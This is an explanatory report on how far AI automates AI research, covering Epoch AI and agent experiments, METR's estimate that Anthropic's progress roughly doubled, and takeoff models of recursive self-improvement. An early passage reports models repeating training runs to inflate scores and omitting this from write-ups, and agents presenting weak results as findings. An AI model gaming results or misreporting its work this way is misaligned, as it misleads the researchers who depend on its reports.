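AI did much worse when it had to invent a method and test for itself whether the method worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI published in October. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new post-training technique, and gave each model 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique humans had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper about that technique or had internet access.

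Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times, that figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older techniques.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Their own records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Researchers had to check every result, and such checks use up some of the time that automation should save. A team that skipped them could adopt a useless method for its next model.

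Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not match the paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledging it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks, though they think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left even more for the AI to decide. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors graded one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out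 of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the human authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times and identified many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents needed to redesign their experiments, but they mostly added caveats to the text instead.

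Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who knew an AI had written them, might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI R&D abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

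Epoch AI has also tried the latest models on its own everyday work, which includes planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported average scores of 65% for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) later tested their successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

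These failures do not rule out a high labour uplift. An agent that can't finish a project alone may still save a researcher weeks if the researcher chooses the question, notices dead ends and decides when the evidence is good enough. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development work, which is an arrangement of this kind. The estimate is far below the 80% share of merged lines of code, and it covers more of the research process. But converting this share of work into a speed would require knowing how long people spend on supervision and on the other 74%.

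### More code, but few signs of faster algorithms

If AI had greatly accelerated AI research everywhere, better algorithms should be appearing faster. The volume of code has risen sharply. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026. To check for a similar rise in results, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked records on seven algorithmic problems, including image recognition, file compression, chess and the training of a small language model. By August 2026, none showed a clear change of pace like those METR saw in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, although language models had contributed to two of the seven.

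This is only indirect evidence about frontier companies, which keep their best training methods secret and have far more computing power than most people who compete for public records. But it suggests that writing fourteen times as much code doesn't necessarily lead to anywhere near fourteen times as many discoveries. How fast a company's models improve overall is a separate measurement.

### How to read a new claim

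Suppose a company announces that AI makes its engineers five times faster. Four questions help to turn this into an estimate of labour uplift.

1. Which tasks does the figure cover, and how much of the job did they take up before AI? A fivefold gain on bug fixes may leave planning and the interpretation of experiments unchanged.
2. What is the baseline? Many surveys compare today's AI with no AI at all, which overstates recent change. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so by their own account they became about 1.5 times as productive over that year.
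3. Who chose the people and the tasks? Volunteers who love AI can push an estimate up, and developers who withhold their best AI tasks can push it down.
4. Does the figure include the time people spend on checking and repair? Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, so a faster author may simply create a longer queue for someone else.

In this hypothetical case, a typical task used to take an engineer 10 hours and now takes 2. Reviewing the result used to take a colleague half an hour but now takes 2 hours, because there is more code and the engineer who submits it knows it less well. The total has fallen from 10.5 hours to 4, so the company completes about 2.6 times as many of these tasks per hour of staff time. If these tasks used to fill 40% of working time and AI has not changed the rest, all the work together now takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.75, of the time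 it used to. The labour uplift is then about 1.3, or lower if the company picked the tasks on which AI does best.

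## Measuring how much faster whole laboratories advance

Researchers can also estimate a company's pace from its models, without knowing how productive its staff are. They score each new model, plot the scores against time and check whether the line has become steeper. If it has, they still need to work out whether AI is the cause. A company that starts to rely on AI for research is often also hiring, buying chips and trying new training methods, any of which could speed it up.

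### From test scores to a speed

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because models soon go from failing most of its questions to passing nearly all of them. A capabilities index covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how to build one from mathematics tests. The method assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

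**chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))**

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best match every model's results on every question. Epoch AI then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

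These points have no natural size, so what matters is how fast the scores rise:

**progress multiple = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it**

A company whose best models used to gain 15 points a year on the index and now gain 30 has a progress multiple of 2. This assumes that a point near the top of the scale is worth the same as one lower down. If the hardest questions are further apart in difficulty than the index allows for, recent progress has been faster than it looks.

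Finding the break in the trend takes care, because a flexible curve can fit past scores well and still predict badly. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, using only earlier data each time, and compared how well each curve predicted the next six months. Progress on three of the measures had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the models before them. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier models.

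Epoch AI linked that speedup to changes in how developers trained and ran models, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. A new training method can therefore speed up progress on these measures even if people do all the research. The three measures that showed the speedup also consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

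### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic used far more internal information than outsiders normally get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data.

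METR also learned when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated multiple from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

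That 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, a longer baseline than the twelve months in Cotra's summary. After also weighing other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The table shows how the estimate varies and how long an advance that used to take 180 days would take at each value.

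| Estimate | Progress multiple | Days for the same advance |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 | 95 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 120 to 64 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 | 164 to 62 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 129 |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 | 138 to 60 |

If Anthropic used all its extra speed to release models sooner, a repair that takes 135 days would be just in time at a speed multiple of 1.3 and 40 days late at 1.9.

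The confidence interval understates the estimate's uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. More careful calculations from the same scores therefore can't determine whether Anthropic has barely sped up or nearly tripled its pace.

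Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide to real ability. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later rise.

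Pooling data from several companies can create the opposite error. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, without either company having to grow faster. Similarly, the line through the best models from all developers can steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

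METR rejected the idea that Anthropic had made only a single jump. But dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If part of the gain came from a one-time move to a larger kind of model, that part brought one successor forward but won't do the same for later models. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that they are other versions of the same pre-trained networks. If so, they add less independent evidence than two new models would.

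### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

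Computing power might also explain more of the acceleration than METR's estimate allows. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as for training the final model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

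A simple example shows why the share falls so far. Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula, in which the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI triples the work researchers get done and the company also triples their computing power, research becomes three times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 3^0.55, or 1.83, times as fast. That is a gain of 0.83 out of a total gain of 2, or about 41%.

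This argument depends on how much Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli reasons from the company's incentives, whereas Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that growth in computing power has not accelerated. And if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still the original cause of the progress those chips produced.

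The cause of the speedup makes no difference for a flaw in a model already in use, because the successor arrives early either way. The cause matters more for later models, because a speedup from AI could grow as models get better at research, while one from hiring or extra chips lasts only as long as the company can keep adding people and chips at the higher rate.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI. Mowshowitz says they also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

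Some of METR's claims are therefore much easier to check than others. Outsiders can fit their own lines to the published index scores, as dprkay did, but they have to trust the scores. They can't check the 80% figure at all, nor METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers that finding part of what makes the result significant. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

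The hidden evidence might not persuade everyone who saw it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

On the other hand, METR had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is a nonprofit that relies on donations. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research speed Tadepalli uses, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

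Anthropic's private figures were also close to METR's. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

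The outside review also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but that those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for research automation. METR published this on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers. That is longer than the 105 days between the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Mythos 5.

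### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra starts from METR's finding that progress has doubled and estimates that Anthropic's labour uplift is around 10. Cotra measures capabilities by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Anthropic has called improvements in that efficiency "compute multipliers".

Suppose effective compute used to double three times a year, twice because of better algorithms and once because of larger training runs. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute doubles six times a year. Larger training runs still supply one doubling, so algorithms have to supply five instead of two, or 2.5 times as many. If algorithms had supplied only half of past progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because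 the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, Cotra converts faster algorithmic research into extra labour with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

**speed of algorithmic research = labour^α × experiment compute^(1−α)**

Cotra sets α at 0.5. Doubling both labour and experiment compute then doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.41. If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, a 2.5-fold speedup requires 2.5², or 6.25, times as much labour.

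That figure applies when the faster pace begins, before researchers have used up the easy ideas. Suppose research effort, counting staff and computing power together, used to grow by 50% a year, just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, researchers have made as much progress as they used to make in 15 months, so they are missing nine months of growth in effort, a factor of 1.5^0.75, or 1.36. If extra labour alone makes up the difference, it must rise by a factor of 1.36², or 1.84, which takes the uplift from 6.25 to about 11.5. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but if effort used to double every year, the same calculation gives about 18.

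The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out this last adjustment, so each result is a starting value.

| Assumption | Speedup needed in algorithmic research | Labour uplift at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles because of AI, algorithms supplied two thirds of past progress, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms supplied half of past progress | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| α = 0.7 (labour matters more) | 2.5 | 3.7 |
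| α = 0.3 (experiments matter more) | 2.5 | 21 |
| Experiment compute is 1.5 times its old trend | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| AI caused 80% of the doubling | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| AI caused half of the doubling | 1.75 | 3.1 |
| The progress multiple is only 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The exponent has the largest effect, and nobody has measured it well. The values 0.3 and 0.7 are the ends of the range that Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible.

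The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. Some economists doubt this and expect research to go only as fast as its scarcer input allows. Davidson argues that METR's result rules out the strongest version of their view, because progress roughly doubled while only labour accelerated. Bottlenecks could still appear at higher speeds. Davidson's argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew faster too.

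Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average, though METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. Kwa's estimate from code output is much lower, at about 2.5. Cotra's formula turns 2.5 into a progress multiple of about 1.4, the same as METR's figure for all developers. But Kwa counted only the effect of coding agents and used data up to June, so AI help with other work and stronger models by October could explain part of the gap.

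If the true uplift is near 10, Anthropic's researchers do about ten days of work in the time a reviewer without AI does one.

### Google DeepMind's different account

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

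A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed a larger role to AI. In an interview published on 29 November, he told the *Financial Times* (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*) that recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He also credited AI with the faster launch schedule, but did not say that the process ran without people.

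Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, an average of one every 12 days. They differed in how they traded speed against depth, so this doesn't mean Google was training a new generation every 12 days.

The two accounts can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year to keep its pace. AI could supply much of that effort and be a major factor in the latest gains, even if the company's models improve no faster than before. The statements also had different purposes, since acceleration is a warning sign in a safety report but closer to a selling point in an interview about new products. Google's systems may also have improved between October and late November, though a few weeks is a short time for a large change.

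It is harder to tell whether Google really advances more slowly than Anthropic. METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with other companies having sped up less, but METR's own explanations concern how well the scores reflect ability. The companies may also measure progress differently, and a modest speedup is easy to miss over a short period. Some reasonable analyses of Anthropic's scores give a multiple as low as 1.1, which would probably look like steady progress in a company report. The comparison would be much more reliable if METR had the same access to Google as to Anthropic and applied the same index, dates and assumptions to both companies' unreleased models.

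### Discovery rates in other fields

Researchers can use public discoveries to check whether progress is speeding up without relying on any company's internal data. In August 2026, METR compared the pace of discovery before and after the start of that year. It saw no clear change in its seven data series on algorithms, but it saw a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could use.

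| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI's role in this is clearest for OpenSSL, where METR confirmed that AI found 18 of the 39. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's entries credited AI, so either people used it without crediting it or they were searching harder.

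The count of disclosed vulnerabilities overstates the change in serious flaws. METR found that the more severe categories had generally accelerated less. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45%, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by 10%. Some of that gap may close later, since attackers often take months or years to use a flaw.

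In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but found it hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the listed problems in 2026, which it treated as weak evidence of acceleration.

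METR suggests several reasons why algorithms might have lagged behind. People may have spent less on using AI to improve them, or the problems may suit AI less well. Companies may also keep their improvements secret, so Anthropic could have sped up as much as METR estimates without any effect on public records.

Even a large improvement to one algorithm may do little to shorten a whole training run. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, made one vital piece of Gemini's code 23% faster in 2025. That cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

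## Projecting the speed-up with takeoff models

METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. How much time is left before later models arrive depends on whether that pace holds, slows or keeps rising. Researchers explore this with takeoff models, which simulate the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. In these simulations, better AI does more research, which improves AI further, while new ideas become harder to find.

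### The feedback loop as an equation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates what happens once AI does all the research at one company. The company gets no more chips, so all progress comes from software, meaning better algorithms, data, fine-tuning and ways of running a model. Software has doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Slightly rearranged, the growth equation is

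**growth rate of software = constant × (labour^α × experiment compute^(1−α))^λ ÷ software^β**

The inner brackets contain the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used to estimate Anthropic's labour uplift. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

After full automation, AI supplies the labour, so a doubling of software also doubles the labour. That multiplies the pace of research by 2^(αλ), but the same doubling makes further progress 2^β times harder. If experiment compute stays fixed, then

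**time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(β − αλ)**

Whether this speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to software research, r = αλ ÷ β. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the next doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, the next doubling takes longer. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Because r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, researchers can estimate it from past data on how many people worked on a problem and how much the algorithms improved.

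The table shows five doublings for one value of r below 1 and one above 1. In both series, the first doubling takes 30 days and αλ is 0.3, Forethought's middle value.

| Doubling | Days if r = 2 | Days if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 27 | 37 |
| Third | 24 | 45 |
| Fourth | 22 | 56 |
| Fifth | 20 | 69 |
| All five | 123 | 237 |

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. If that went on forever, software would double infinitely many times in only 304 days. Since this is impossible, Forethought adds a limit to how far software can improve. Every doubling lowers r by the same amount, and r reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore starts to slow once r drops below 1, however fast it was at first.

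### Where the inputs come from

Eth and Davidson had argued earlier in 2025, mainly from estimates of r, that AI progress could accelerate after full automation. Forethought builds on their work by estimating r from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, then adjusting the estimate for ways an automated AI company would differ.

| Step | Estimate of r so far |
|---|---|
| In image recognition, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
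| More efficient training also produces more capable AI (×2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other post-training methods add further gains (×1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to design new algorithms for (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by about 2030 (−0.5) | 1.2 |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. r falls to 1 after only a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, so in this middle case progress speeds up slightly and then slows. Forethought treats anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, which leaves about a 60% chance that r starts above 1.

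The model also requires an estimate of how much faster software improves on the day AI takes over the research. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. In the growth equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast has a larger effect, 30^0.5 or 5.5, because it causes no crowding. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

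Five AI researchers who were surveyed thought that fully automating AI research would speed up overall progress about fivefold on average, which implies a tenfold speedup for software if software accounts for half of progress. When they considered each source of the speedup separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speedup. Forethought chose a middle value of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

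The distance to the ceiling is the least certain input. Forethought supposes that the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations to train, compared with roughly 10²⁴ for everything a human brain learns in a lifetime. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, training could become a hundred to a million times more efficient (2 to 6 powers of ten) before it matched human learning. It could also become much more efficient than human learning, since people see little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their lives on things irrelevant to AI research. Forethought estimated that these further gains could add 4 to 14 powers of ten, but cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. The total is 6 to 16 powers of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress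 at that pace.

### Three years of progress in one

Forethought ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A year of progress here means the past yearly gain from better software and more computing power combined, so making three years of progress in one without more chips requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Forethought also tried a version that puts part of each software gain into shortening training runs, and the results barely changed. In a version where AI's contribution built up gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32%, but that version also used more optimistic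 values for r and the ceiling.

The model assumes that the simulated company never pauses to let people understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or assess legal risks. This matters a great deal for correcting mistakes, because any time spent on such work would add to the times in the model.

The exact equations can also make the estimates seem more precise than they are. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. Its factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Those two values would give a final r of about 1.0 and 1.5 respectively. In the middle case, leaving out the adjustment for post-training lowers r to 0.8, so one judgement about fine-tuning and prompting can decide whether progress speeds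 up or slows down.

The 60% result is less fragile than this suggests, because it depends more on the initial speedup than on r. If software improves eight times as fast on the first day and r is exactly 1, the company makes four years of overall progress in the first year with no further acceleration. But making ten years of progress in one year from the same starting point requires r to stay well above 1 for a long time and the ceiling to be far away.

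### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project puts more weight on what AI researchers can do than on how efficient their algorithms are. Its members became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median forecasts were later.

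AI 2027's supporting *Takeoff Forecast* set out a series of milestones, starting with a superhuman coder, an AI that could do the best human coder's job faster and was cheap enough to run in many copies. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI, then how much AI would speed up the work. In the middle case, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before.

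AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this method in December. It also corrected the group's older model of when AI would automate coding, which had not properly accounted for ideas getting harder to find. In the older model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. Fixing this and other problems made the group's median date for full coding automation about three to five years later.

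The new model has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff. The model estimates when that will happen by extending the trend in METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model then adjusts the trend for changes in computing power, staff numbers and the speedup from AI.

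In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Coding AI lets a company run experiments sooner, but the company soon has more code than its chips can test. With better taste, the company learns more from each experiment, which helps even when computing power is scarce. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and no longer needs people for AI research. The forecasters call an AI at this level a superhuman AI researcher.

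In the third stage, the AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The forecasters count an AI as superintelligent once its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over a median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some simulations reach this point within months of automating research, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

Research taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if it improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Eli Lifland's middle values it doesn't, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. If one doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 14 and 17 months. With the older forecast's ratio, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, so the next two would take about 8 and 6 months. Successive doublings became faster in 38%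 of Lifland's simulations. Even when taste alone isn't enough, growing computing power and better coding can still shorten the takeoff.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Lifland's model | Lifland's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the odds mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds hardware and speeds up the wider economy. AI companies might also switch to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusted the model's takeoff speeds less than its dates for coding automation, because researchers understand so little about what happens after full automation.

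The model has two advantages over Forethought's. It includes growth in computing power, and it uses research taste, which the forecasters find more natural to measure than an equivalent number of parallel workers. But the forecasters estimated only indirectly how fast AI's research taste improves, based on how quickly AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on various other measures.

### A model with fewer inputs

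In February 2026, Kwa published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which presents a model with 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa objected that the larger model depends too much on time horizon. Changing only the input that controls whether time horizon grows faster than exponentially could move that model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

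Kwa instead tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. AI finishes its share so quickly that only the human share takes any time, and people put all their effort into that. Labour uplift is therefore

**labour uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)**

The uplift is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows and never quite reaches 100%. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times what it was.

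Software in this model does not improve much faster on average than it did at the start. Kwa assumes that AI efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Nine years at that pace would make AI about two million times as efficient, and most simulations end up between a thousand and ten million times. Their average pace is therefore about 0.5 to 1.1 times the starting one.

The difference arises because further progress gets harder as software improves. With β at 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, progress is about 1,800 times harder once software is 100,000 times better. A thousandfold increase in research output does not fully offset that.

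Labour also counts for less in Kwa's model than in Forethought's. The exponent on labour is around 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range, compared with 0.3 in Forethought's model, so a hundredfold labour uplift makes research about 2.5 times as fast instead of 4 times. Kwa calls the input values educated guesses, but made some assumptions deliberately conservative, such as that AI never automates all of the research. Kwa's model doesn't include research taste separately, and Kwa doesn't use it to forecast what happens after AI overtakes human researchers. The model is better evidence that automation can go very far without an explosion than that an explosion won't happen. METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled also fits poorly with a steady average, although one company can outpace a nine-year average for a while.

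Kwa still expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. They later revised the figure to about 75%. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

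By August the forecasters had also become dissatisfied with time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

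The doubling time matters most in this calculation. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after an adjustment for Mythos Preview arriving ahead of trend. Using that figure would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

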